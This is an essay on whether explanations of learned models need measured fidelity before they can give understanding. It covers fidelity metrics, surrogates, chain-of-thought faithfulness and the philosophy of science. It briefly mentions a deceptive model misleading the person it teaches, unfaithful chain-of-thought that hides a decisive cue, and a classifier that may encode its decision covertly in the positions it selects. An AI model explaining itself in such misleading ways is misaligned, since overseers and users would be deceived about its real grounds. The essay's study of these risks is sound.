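# Whether an explanation of a learned model must be numerically accurate before people can understand it

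## What counts as an explanation of a learned model, and how its accuracy is measured

A learned model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to data, called parameters, rather than from rules a person wrote. A bank can build one for lending by feeding in records of past loans and comparing each output with what the borrower did. An algorithm then adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats until the outputs are good enough to use. Neural networks, the best-known kind, range from a handful of parameters to the many billions in the large language models behind chatbots.

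Nobody chooses a learned model's individual parameters, so there is no design document to consult. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) points out that a researcher can read every parameter exactly, compute the output for any input, repeat any experiment perfectly and alter any internal value at will, and still not understand the system. As a network processes an input, each of its layers (the successive stages of the calculation) produces a list of numbers, called the activation at that layer. Anyone with access to the network can print these lists in full, but the numbers are unlabelled. The *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the AI company Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its research, states that nobody really knows how modern large language models work internally.

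Researchers disagree about what counts as an explanation of a learned model. Those who take the accuracy-first view say that a conceptual or plain-language account of a model is not an explanation until someone has measured how closely it matches the model. Those who take the accessibility view say that an explanation is for someone, often a layperson, and should be judged by what that person can understand and do with it.

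### One decision, overall behaviour, or the mechanism inside

A refused loan applicant wants to know why her score was low. A regulator may care more about how scores depend on income and debt across all applicants, and an engineer may want to know which calculation inside the network turns the application into a score. An explanation that answers one of these questions can be useless or false as an answer to the others.

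*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) gives the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. "The output equals the input" completely explains its behaviour on positive inputs but is wrong for every negative one. Researchers call an explanation local if it covers a single prediction or a small region of inputs, and global if it covers the model's overall behaviour. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods for language models into these two groups, and includes methods that examine the internal mechanism in both.

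People often explain a model's behaviour with a surrogate, a simpler model, such as a short list of rules, built to imitate the original and read in its place. A surrogate can match every output without matching the mechanism, because different calculations can give the same answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the model's activations at each layer.

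Claims about mechanism need a different kind of check, called an intervention test. For example, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5 answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One possible explanation is that the network first arrives at "Texas" and then at the capital. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes how researchers tested this explanation. They suppressed the internal component associated with Texas and substituted one for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the substitution should have had a different effect or none.

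### Faithful, plausible, or right about the world

An explanation can convince its readers without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They describe systems in which an extra component, trained on explanations written by people, produces a text to accompany each decision. The text will sound like something a person would say, but nothing ensures that it reflects the calculation that produced the decision. They worry that a judge could see a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistake that explanation for the model's real grounds.

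Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking readers whether an explanation seems faithful does not help, since a person who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve users' work without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have no connection with how the model decides. Usefulness is better treated as a separate quality, which Sun (2026) calls utility in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

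Whether an explanation looks right or odd is a poor guide to its accuracy. A heat map, for example, marks the regions of an image that supposedly drove a classification. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) observes that when a heat map highlights the wrong region, a viewer cannot tell whether the explanation method or the model has failed.

An explanation's accuracy is separate from the model's task accuracy, which is how often the model gets its own task right. A faithful explanation of a bad model reproduces the model's mistakes. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) built simple surrogates for networks that predict numerical quantities and found that a surrogate could follow a network closely but miss the gains that made the network better than simpler models. Several of these close surrogates predicted the real data worse than a linear model fitted directly to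 it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and the two will always differ on some input. They want a graded standard that can certify an explanation as faithful enough for a given use.

### Agreement rate and fraction of variance explained

Fidelity is a numerical measure of how closely a model's behaviour matches what an explanation implies. It is an attempt to measure faithfulness, and it assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, an assumption Jacovi and Goldberg make explicit. Where the assumption fails, a fidelity score for outputs still describes behaviour correctly but doesn't show how the model produces it.

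Write f(x) for the model's output on an input x, and g(x) for the output that the explanation predicts. The simplest measure, the agreement rate, counts matching decisions:

agreement rate = (number of inputs on which f and g give the same decision) / (number of inputs tested)

The other basic measure, the fraction of variance explained (FVE), uses the size of each error:

FVE = 1 − Σ(f(x) − g(x))² / Σ(f(x) − m)²

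Here m is the mean of the model's outputs over the tested inputs, and Σ means adding up over those inputs. The denominator is the error from always guessing the mean. An FVE of 1 is therefore an exact match, 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse. Statisticians call this quantity R², and *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses it under that name to score local surrogates. For activations, f(x) and g(x) are lists of numbers, and the squared distance between two lists replaces the squared difference, as in the formula in *SharedSAE* (2026).

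In a hypothetical example, a loan model scores five applicants between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.6. Someone offers a simple rule as an explanation of the model.

| Applicant | Model's score | Rule's prediction | Squared error of the rule | Squared error of guessing 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
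| E | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Total | | | 0.04 | 0.40 |

The FVE is 1 − 0.04/0.40 = 0.90. If the bank lends to everyone who scores above 0.5, the model and the rule both refuse A and B and accept the rest, so the agreement rate is 100%. If the cut-off is 0.35 instead, the model accepts B but the rule still refuses B. Agreement falls to 80%, even though the model and the rule haven't changed and the FVE is still 0.90.

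The agreement rate depends only on which side of the cut-off each score falls. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, notes that probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 become the same yes-or-no label. A rule that predicted 0.49 for A and B and 0.51 for the other three would agree with every decision at the 0.5 cut-off but have an FVE of about −0.06, slightly worse than guessing the mean. Conversely, a rule that was exact for A, D and E but gave B 0.51 and C 0.49 would have an FVE of 0.94 but get two decisions in five wrong. An applicant who wants to know whether she will get the loan needs the agreement rate, but she needs something like FVE if she wants to know how far she fell short.

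Neither number depends on who repays. Suppose the model is wrong about A, who would have repaid, and E, who defaults, but right about the other three. Its task accuracy is then 60%, but the original rule still agrees with it perfectly because the rule reproduces both mistakes.

Every such score also depends on the inputs used to compute it. Burger fitted surrogates around chosen points and compared them with a constant forecast, using a score of the same form as FVE. The surrogates averaged 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood but only 0.258 close to the points they were supposed to explain. A reconstruction can also score well overall but poorly on part of the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports reconstructions that captured 99.96% of the variance in a network's activations but missed a third of the variance outside a single dominant direction. There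 are many other scores and no agreed standard for choosing among them. Dembinsky and colleagues found 362 relevant publications and sorted their metrics into 41 groups.

### Why a sentence has no fidelity of its own

An explanation may also be a sentence without numbers, such as "higher income raises the score". This sentence does not define a g(x), so neither formula applies until someone decides what it predicts.

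Applicants A to E earn 20,000, 30,000, 40,000, 50,000 and 60,000. If the sentence means only that the higher earner of any two gets the higher score, it is right about all ten pairs. If it means that scores rise in a straight line from 0.2 to 1.0, its FVE is 1. A flatter line from 0.5 to 0.7 is equally consistent with the sentence, but its FVE is 0.44. "Raises" might also be a causal claim, which can be tested by changing one applicant's income, keeping the rest of the form the same, and running the model again. The sentence would fail this test if the model relied on age rather than income and the older applicants happened to earn more, even though it would still be right about all ten pairs.

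A fidelity score for a sentence measures both the sentence and the procedure that turns it into predictions. In forward simulation, which Jacovi and Goldberg describe, people see an input and an explanation and try to predict the model's decision. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a model instead of a person. One copy of the language model Claude describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. In both cases, the score depends partly on the ability of the person or model reading the sentence. A poor reader can give a true sentence a low score. Šekrst and Geld object that, in Anthropic's method, a clever reader may recover the right numbers from a false sentence that contains enough clues.

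### What "prerequisite" could mean

The claim that measured fidelity is a prerequisite for any conceptual or plain-language explanation can mean three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

Numerical accuracy can be part of the definition of an explanation. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, comes close to this view in *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small networks for study. For ARC, an explanation of a model amounts to a mechanistic estimate of its loss, the error that training minimised. The estimate is deduced from the model's structure rather than inferred from sample runs. On this account, a paragraph of prose with no estimate attached is not an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a weaker requirement, that a valid mechanistic explanation be falsifiable, which the companion paper *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) takes to mean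 that it yields testable predictions. The income sentence would meet that condition once someone specified what it predicts, even before anyone ran the test. Erasmus and colleagues hold that an explanation must map accurately onto the world, whether or not it produces understanding, but an explanation can be accurate without anyone having measured its accuracy.

Alternatively, measurement may be what justifies believing an explanation. On this view, an untested sentence can be an explanation, even a correct one, but nobody yet has good grounds to rely on it. Anthropic's practice fits this view. Its method's descriptions sometimes invent details, so the team reads them for recurring themes and tries to corroborate findings by independent methods before fully trusting them. Likewise, the judge with the plausible but unfaithful explanation lacks a reason to believe it.

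The word may also refer to the order of work, with numbers first and plain language afterwards. That order is hard to follow literally, because a sentence has to exist before anyone can score it, and in the Dallas case the researchers had their hypothesis before they intervened. A more workable version would have researchers hold back the plain-language account until they finish the test. ARC uses "prerequisite" for a different order, from small models to large ones, when it calls full understanding of its tiny models practically a prerequisite for the ambitious kind of work on large language models. This doesn't settle whether numbers must come before words for any one model.

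On every reading, whether accuracy is necessary for understanding is a separate question from whether it is sufficient. A complete list of a network's parameters and operations reproduces its outputs exactly, so it gets perfect scores on both fidelity measures. Erasmus and colleagues accept such a list as a genuine explanation but say most users could not understand it.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a less extreme case, in which a text classifier first selects words and then makes a decision from those words alone. The selected words are a faithful record of what the second stage received. Yet when Jacovi and Goldberg hid the words and kept only the positions selected, a separate classifier could predict the decision on a set of news articles 35 to 42% of the time, against 25% by chance. The first stage may therefore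 be encoding the decision in the positions it selects, while a reader assumes that the decision was based on the meaning of the words. The experiment does not prove that this happens, but it shows that the design does not rule it out.

Cases like these count against the idea that fidelity is enough, but they don't bear on whether it is needed. Evidence against the need for it would have to come from people who understood a model through an account that nobody had measured. Even such evidence would count more against the claim about what an explanation is than against the claim about justification, because those people might have been lucky in the account they were given.

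## The case for accuracy first and the case for accessibility

The case for accuracy first is that an explanation makes claims about a model, so someone has to measure how well it fits the model before anyone relies on it. If a claim leads to no measurable prediction, nobody can show that it is wrong. Readers' reactions can't replace that measurement, because readers may find fluent text or a striking picture convincing whether or not it is true.

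The case for accessibility starts from the idea that an explanation succeeds when its reader can predict what the model will do, contest a decision or make a better one. No reader can take in an exact account of a large network, so anyone who explains such a network has to simplify it.

Hardly anyone defends either argument without reservations, and the reservations affect what "prerequisite" can mean.

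### Why words need a test behind them

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) uses "explanation" to mean an account of how a model works, not how the world works. Weak kidneys may be a good medical reason to lower a dose, but a model may have recommended the lower dose without taking the patient's kidneys into account.

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) give the fullest defence of the demand for testable claims in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, where they warn that "an unquantifiable hypothesis risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis". They show how to repair a vague claim about neurons (the individual units of a network) that respond mainly to one feature, such as curves. The claim that such neurons are the foundation of how a network functions makes no specific prediction. The claim that they should exist if they matter is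 at least falsifiable, but finding some would not show that the network depends on them. A better version predicts that task accuracy will fall when researchers switch them off, and the strongest version also predicts where it will fall and by how much. For example, switching off curve neurons should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to how selective the neurons are. Researchers should compare that reduction with the effect of removing curve-related patterns spread across many neurons.

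A test must also be able to separate rival explanations. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) imagine a translation model trained on data in which every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. One neuron is active whenever the model translates "the doctor" into Spanish with a masculine article. "This neuron detects doctors" and "this neuron detects men" both fit the training data perfectly, but only a doctor-detecting neuron would mean that the model assigns gender by profession. To tell which explanation is right, researchers need to test the model on sentences the training data lacks, about women doctors or men in other jobs. Lee and colleagues want claims about a model's inner workings to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and they think many current ones fall short.

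Some evidence supports the worry about persuasion. Leavitt and Morcos describe tests in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random ones. Many heat-map methods still produced nearly identical maps. The maps often resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that finds outlines in a picture without using the network. Outlines look important to people, so the maps looked sensible even when they carried little information about the model.

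Language models add to the difficulty because they can write explanations of themselves. *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (Goldblum, Anandkumar and colleagues, 2023) asked researchers whether models that can do this need to be interpretable. Kyunghyun Cho answered that self-explanation has nothing to do with interpretability, because nothing guarantees a strong tie between the text and the mechanism that produced the prediction. Melanie Mitchell also saw no guarantee that the text would relate to the model's actual process. Neither said that self-explanations are always false, or that a fidelity score must come before any explanation in words. Cho also doubted that people need to understand a model before using it. Doctors prescribe many drugs whose exact mechanism nobody knows, because controlled trials have shown that they work.

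Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, apply the same concern to chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They advise against treating it as sufficient for interpretability without further verification, and want any claim based on it to include an assessment of its faithfulness. They would keep using it for communication and monitoring models.

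One test of a model's written reasoning puts a cue in the prompt and counts the reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the cue. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that some of this apparent unfaithfulness is only incompleteness, because the text is a compressed account and cannot reasonably include every influence on the answer. The objection works well for minor influences, but if the cue decided the answer, a reader who isn't told about it will come away with the wrong reason, even if every sentence in the text is true.

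None of this shows that every explanation needs a number. Leavitt and Morcos accept that researchers cannot quantify every method, and they call intuition an essential first step. Preetum Nakkiran, another researcher whom Goldblum and colleagues interviewed, warned that insisting on full mathematical rigour would prevent the study of real phenomena, and gave evolution and germ theory as examples of understanding that is not formal or quantitative. Nakkiran was talking about theories of deep learning in general, not explanations of one model. Still, these examples are a stronger argument against requiring a number than against requiring a test, since germ theory made predictions that doctors could check.

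### Rudin's argument about perfect explanations

Rudin's best-known argument is that "explanations must be wrong" when they come from a surrogate, a model built to imitate the original. If the surrogate were completely faithful to what the original computes, it would equal the original, and nobody would need the original. If people could also read the surrogate, the task would have had a readable model all along. A surrogate that people need alongside the original must therefore differ from it somewhere.

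Even a small difference between an explanation and the model can matter. Rudin points out that a surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case in ten. Users who can't tell which cases those are can't trust the explanation, and so can't trust the model either. This is slightly too strong for someone who already knows the model's decision in her case. A refused loan applicant can see whether a rule reproduces her refusal, but she can't see whether the rule reflects how the model reached it, or whether the rule would still hold if she paid off a debt and applied again.

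A surrogate can match a model's outputs but not its mechanism. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, with race as one of the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems not to be linear and may not use race at all. Criminal history and age are correlated with race, so a surrogate could reproduce most of the predictions from race even if the original used only history and age. Rudin would call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" or "trends" rather than explanations.

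The conclusion Rudin draws is that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read from the start. One such model, built by an algorithm called CORELS, predicts an arrest within two years for three groups:

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On data from Broward County, Florida, its rates of correct and false predictions were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin denies that readability generally reduces task accuracy when the data consist of meaningful, well-structured variables. She also considers a rule against deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable one performs equally well.

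That remedy is not yet available for large language models. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), which Rudin co-wrote, favors readable models where they are feasible but says there is no known way to make a language model readable by design. Explaining these models after training is often the only option.

For language models, someone who holds the accessibility view can accept Rudin's premise and draw the opposite conclusion. If every readable surrogate of a language model must differ from it, perfect fidelity cannot be a condition for explaining the model, because then nobody could explain it. The sensible response would be to accept some error and choose the errors that a particular reader can tolerate. This would still require measurement to find out where the errors are.

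The premise applies only to an explanation that stands in for the whole model. A statement such as "the score never falls when income rises and everything else stays the same" could be exactly true for every possible applicant, but it would be incomplete because it would not determine anyone's score.

An explanation can also be too incomplete to be useful, which Rudin treats as a separate problem. In one of her examples, a heat map of the evidence that a picture shows a Siberian husky looks essentially the same as a heat map of the evidence that it shows a flute. Both may correctly mark the part of the picture the network uses, but neither shows what the network does with it.

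### Explaining as something people do for each other

In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of research in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, Miller (2017) makes the fullest case for judging explanations by their audience. Miller adopts the psychologist Denis Hilton's idea that explaining requires an explainer, something to explain and someone to explain it to. The explainer has to find the causes of an event, choose among them, and convey the choice to a person who already knows some things and not others.

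Miller finds that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind, even if they leave the alternative unsaid. Suppose a program labels a picture as a spider. To someone who expected a beetle, "it has eight legs, and beetles have six" is a good answer, even though it omits the eyes, wings and stingers that a complete account of the classification would mention. To someone who expected an octopus, the same answer would be useless because an octopus also has eight legs. The right reply is that the program only classifies arthropods.

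Explanations have to select among causes, even for simple events. Miller cites a story about a fatal car accident that is only a few paragraphs long, but Hilton's causal chain for it has over 20 events and 30 causes. People explain such an event by picking out one or two causes. Miller concludes that printing out a causal chain is not an explanation, and that lay users can't reasonably be expected to interpret such a chain for most AI models, however it is presented. This reasoning applies even more strongly to a list of billions of parameters.

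Miller also holds that "probabilities probably don't matter", a claim about what an explainer should mention. For example, a student who asks why she got 50% in an exam wants to know what she did wrong, and will not be satisfied to hear that most students got about 50%. Miller says in the same passage that truth and likelihood are important, so the claim does not justify inaccurate explanations.

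Miller is less firm on whether an explanation has to be true. In the review, Miller treats truth as necessary but not sufficient. For example, the space shuttle Challenger exploded because of a faulty seal and because there was oxygen in the atmosphere, but only the seal is worth mentioning, because everyone takes the oxygen for granted. However, Miller says in a footnote that a fact meets the truth condition if it is true or if the listener considers it likely. Elsewhere Miller suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to win trust, but notes that the explainer's aim then differs from the listener's, which is to understand the decision.

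The accessibility argument is weakest on what counts as a successful explanation. If an explanation succeeds when the listener feels satisfied or acts as the explainer hoped, a persuasive falsehood can succeed. The argument is safer if success means that the listener can do something that depends on the model's real behaviour. Jacovi and Goldberg give examples for a classifier that highlights the words behind its decision. A user might dispute the decision by pointing out that the model ignored an important phrase. A developer might use the highlights to find out whether the model chose the wrong words or drew the wrong conclusion from the right ones. Both uses work only if the highlights are correct.

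Miller's account also requires explanations to be supported by evidence. It treats explanation as a form of conversation and adopts the rules of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers say only as much as is needed, keep to what is relevant, and don't say things for which they lack sufficient evidence. Someone who gives a customer an untested explanation of a bank's model breaks the last rule, however clear and relevant the explanation is.

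Researchers often neglect the people who need the explanations. Miller complains that developers judge explanations by their own intuitions, although the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences. About 56% claimed to test faithfulness, while 11% included a user study. The count left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 44% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and the same share struggled to explain results to end users.

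### Two proposals built around the reader

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that a language model should teach people about itself. Over several turns of conversation, the model infers what the user knows and adapts its explanations, and the user gradually understands the model's behavior better. They compare the model to a teacher whose success depends on what the student understands. For instance, a chess model could teach an unfamiliar strategic idea by offering puzzles at the edge of the player's ability and answering questions about them.

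They would show the player new positions, ask whether the idea applies in each, and compare the answers with the model's. This gives an agreement rate like the one used to evaluate a surrogate model, but for a person's understanding. So even people who put accessibility first can measure success with a number that depends on what the model does.

A hypothetical calculation shows how fidelity and readability combine in such a test. Suppose a model makes yes-or-no decisions. An explanation gives the model's decision with probability a if the reader applies it correctly, and the reader applies it correctly with probability r. If the two kinds of error are independent, the reader predicts the model correctly with probability

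ar + (1 − a)(1 − r)

where the second term covers the cases in which two mistakes cancel out. A detailed explanation with a = 0.95 that readers apply correctly only 60% of the time gives 0.59. A simpler one with a = 0.85 and r = 0.95 gives 0.815, so readers do much better with the less accurate explanation. But if a is 0.5, the result is 0.5 whatever the value of r, and no improvement in clarity will help. A test of readers alone also can't show whether a poor result comes from a false explanation or a confusing one, which is a practical reason to measure fidelity separately.

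Kim and colleagues don't offer conversation as a replacement for other methods. They say that it may sacrifice completeness, that models have little understanding of why they behave as they do, and that a deceptive model might mislead the person learning from it. They think methods that examine a model's internals may be better suited to high-stakes safety work, and that rigorous quantitative evaluation remains critical.

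The other proposal, "Explanatory AI", moves further from the model. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding*, Meske, Brenne and colleagues (2026) consider a system that recommends a change in a patient's medication. A standard tool might report the influence of each input as a number: age +0.12, blood pressure −0.08, kidney function +0.15. Drawing partly on interviews with nursing staff and AI experts, they argue that practitioners need to know why the recommendation makes clinical sense. Explanatory AI is therefore built around the question "Why does this make sense?" instead of the standard tool's "How did the model arrive at this output?"

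These questions can have different correct answers. The text about clinical sense could be medically sound and still leave out what drove the recommendation. Miller calls an account of why a decision is good a "justification" and an account of how the system reached it an "explanation". A nurse may well need the justification more when deciding whether to follow the advice, but needs the explanation to find out whether the system has overlooked something.

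Meske and colleagues separate an explanation's plausibility from its fidelity, factual truth, agreement with professional knowledge, and usefulness for the decision. They say plausibility cannot replace any of the others. In their view, an explanation that leaves out computational steps or secondary factors is less complete but still faithful, as long as what remains is true of the thing described. They accept coarser wording if it preserves what matters for the decision and readers know that it is approximate, but they never accept reasons that the system does not support. The higher the stakes, the less an explainer may leave out and the more strictly someone must check the result.

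This rule addresses much of Rudin's worry about surrogates, but it is hard to follow without measuring how much the model's output depends on a factor, since that determines whether the factor is secondary. The rule also falls short when Explanatory AI operates without a separate decision model, because fidelity then means agreement with the source documents, and a faithful text need not describe how any model works.

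### What each side assumes

The two arguments differ partly because they concern different people and questions. Miller deliberately focuses on everyday explanations of particular events, while Leavitt and Morcos mostly discuss general claims about how networks work.

| | Accuracy first | Accessibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to understand | Researchers, auditors and others who must check a claim about the model | The person who asked, often a layperson |
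| What they understand | How the model produces its outputs | Why it gave this output and not another, or why a recommendation makes sense |
| What counts as success | Predictions drawn from the explanation match the model, including after interventions | The person can predict, contest or decide |
| What error is tolerable | A mismatch of known size, small enough for the use | Omissions and coarse wording that don't mislead the person about what matters |
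| Which reading of "prerequisite" it supports | Measurement as grounds for belief; at most, a test before release | Measurement as grounds for belief, if success depends on the model's real behaviour |

Neither argument shows that a numerical score is part of what makes something an explanation, although ARC's definition comes close to implying it. The argument from falsifiability requires only that a claim be testable, not that anyone has tested it. Rudin does refuse to call surrogates explanations, but because they can rely on different features from the model. A surrogate that relies on race when the model doesn't would still be a bad explanation even if it agreed with the model 100% of the time. The accessibility argument also counts against a purely numerical definition, since a complete copy of the parameters would score perfectly but help almost nobody understand the model.

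Both arguments support measurement more as a reason to believe an explanation than as a condition for understanding it. If readers cannot tell a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one, they need another reason to rely on it. The accessibility argument also supports measurement if explanations are meant to help people predict or contest what the model does, but not if they only need to satisfy the listener.

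There is little support for "numbers first" as a rule about the order of work. Leavitt and Morcos start from intuition and test it afterwards, and Kim and colleagues would test the learner after a conversation in words. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that faithfulness is necessary in most cases, but they say their sequence of definitions, properties, evaluations and applications is a logical dependency, not a research workflow. The worry about persuasion does support withholding an untested explanation from people who cannot check it.

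## Philosophical arguments on whether understanding requires accuracy

Philosophers of science debated explanation and understanding long before anyone tried to explain neural networks. Most of their examples are gases, planets and diseases, and most of their arguments concern whether a false account can give someone understanding. The accuracy-first view differs slightly in requiring that someone measure the account's accuracy. A false account can meet this requirement. Physicists, for instance, use models they know are false but whose errors they have measured carefully.

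### The feeling of having understood

Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, date the turning point in the modern debate to 1948, when Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed that to explain an event is to deduce it from general laws and the particular circumstances. For example, we can explain why a pipe burst by deducing it from the law that water expands when it freezes and the facts that the pipe was sealed and full of water and that the temperature fell well below zero. Hempel required every statement in such an explanation to be true.

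For Hempel, an explanation lets people understand why an event happened only in the sense that its deduction shows the event "was to be expected". He left the question of whether a particular listener can follow the deduction to psychologists. Páez (2020) writes in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that the first philosophers of explanation saw understanding as a psychological by-product that their theories could leave out.

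Hempel's account only partly supports the accuracy-first view, because he required explanations to be true but did not require measurement. It supports the accessibility view even less, because a deduction that no human could follow would still count as an explanation.

Trout (2002), in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, argued against relying on people's sense of understanding to settle the matter. People tend to stop looking for an explanation once one feels right, and Trout traces that feeling partly to two well-documented biases. Overconfidence makes people, including scientists, surer of their judgments than their record warrants, and hindsight makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. For example, the physician Galen was presumably satisfied when he traced melancholy to black bile, and the alchemist Paracelsus was certain that he had found a universal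 medicine, which he said had cured diseases including leprosy and cancer.

Requiring an explanation to be plausible and coherent does not ensure that it is true, because people judge plausibility by the theories they already hold. Someone with a badly false theory will find false explanations plausible. Trout concludes that the feeling of understanding is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation, and that it is a valid sign of understanding only if the explanation is true or accurate.

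Trout also mentions people whose confidence was justified. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin compared estimates of the same molecular quantity from widely different phenomena, found that they agreed, and concluded that molecules almost certainly exist. Perrin may have felt no surer than Galen did, but he had independent measurements that could have disagreed. This is good support for measurement as grounds for belief, but weaker support for the idea that an explanation must itself be numerical, because the claim that molecules exist is not numerical.

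Trout's argument counts against taking a listener's satisfaction as evidence that an explanation is good. Experimenters have since looked for the same false confidence in people who read explanations of learned models. The argument does not count against treating understanding as an ability.

### Recognising consequences without calculating

*A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) proposes that a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. Whether they can depends on their skills and background knowledge, so a theory that baffles one generation may be intelligible to the next.

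According to the kinetic theory, a gas consists of tiny particles that move about and hit the walls of their container. Heating the gas makes the particles move faster, so they hit the walls harder and more often, and the pressure rises. Pushing in a piston gives the particles less room, so they hit the walls more often, and the pressure also rises. A person who reasons this way has worked out two consequences of the theory without solving an equation.

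Knowing a true statement is not enough to give someone this ability. Páez describes a person who has often heard, correctly, that greenhouse gases cause most global warming, but has never thought about how. This person has no idea what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a huge volcanic eruption. Páez would say the person knows why the earth is warming but doesn't understand why.

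If one wants to understand only the theory itself, one can recognise its consequences without anyone having checked the numbers. The rise in pressure follows from the assumptions about particles, and would follow from them even if there were no particles. Eighteenth-century chemists could also understand the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and could tell what to expect if it were true, although no such substance exists.

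Understanding gases takes more than understanding a theory of gases, because the theory's consequences must actually occur. Checking this requires observation but little measurement. It is enough to see that the pressure rises when a piston compresses the gas.

Knowing the direction of each effect is not enough when two influences oppose each other. Suppose someone heats a gas and lets it expand at the same time. The heat raises the pressure and the expansion lowers it, and picturing the gas as flying particles does not show which effect is larger. If the absolute temperature rises by 10% and the volume by 20%, the pressure falls by about 8%, but we have to calculate to find this out. Opposed influences are normal in learned models. A loan applicant whose income rises just as she takes on a new debt needs to know which effect is larger, as well as the direction of each.

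A person can therefore have the ability that de Regt and Dieks describe without measurement, but nobody can tell whether it amounts to understanding a particular model without comparing the person's expectations with what the model does. Sometimes it is enough to check whether the person correctly expects the output to rise or fall, but often not when the model has many competing inputs.

### Whether the central claims must be true

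Philosophers call understanding factive if it requires that what a person grasps be true, or nearly so. Hardly anyone applies this requirement to every detail. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that the central propositions must be true, but that a person can still understand a subject while believing some peripheral falsehoods about it.

Michael Strevens treats idealizations, the deliberate falsehoods in scientific models, in a similar way. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* quotes his view that idealized models distort only "details that do not matter to the explanatory target". Real gas molecules are not perfect spheres, for instance, but their shape makes no difference to Boyle's law, under which halving the volume of a gas at a fixed temperature doubles its pressure. A physicist who wants to understand why the law holds can therefore pretend that the molecules are spheres.

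The history of astronomy seems to favour this side. Copernicus put the planets on circular orbits around the sun, which was false but better than Ptolemy's system. Kepler's ellipses were more accurate still, and people who learned them understood the planets better. If all scientific falsehoods were like Copernicus's circles, they would be steps towards the truth.

Catherine Elgin denies that understanding requires accuracy. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin (2022) argues that scientists should neglect some features of the world, because too much information hides patterns. One of her examples, taken from Angela Potochnik, another philosopher who defends idealization, is water dripping from a tap. Just before a drop breaks off, the neck of water is much longer than it is wide, so physicists treat it as a vertical line. They also leave out gravity. These falsehoods allow them to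 solve a set of equations that would otherwise be very complicated, and they find that drops of many different liquids have the same shape at the breaking point.

Potochnik holds that scientists need idealized models because nature is complicated and human minds are limited. Elgin thinks this view undervalues the models. Even someone who could solve the full equations for every tap and every liquid would have many different solutions, and might never notice that gravity was irrelevant or that the same pattern appeared in all of them. In the abstract of *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin (2018) says that even an omniscient God would do well to use idealized models to understand fluids or populations.

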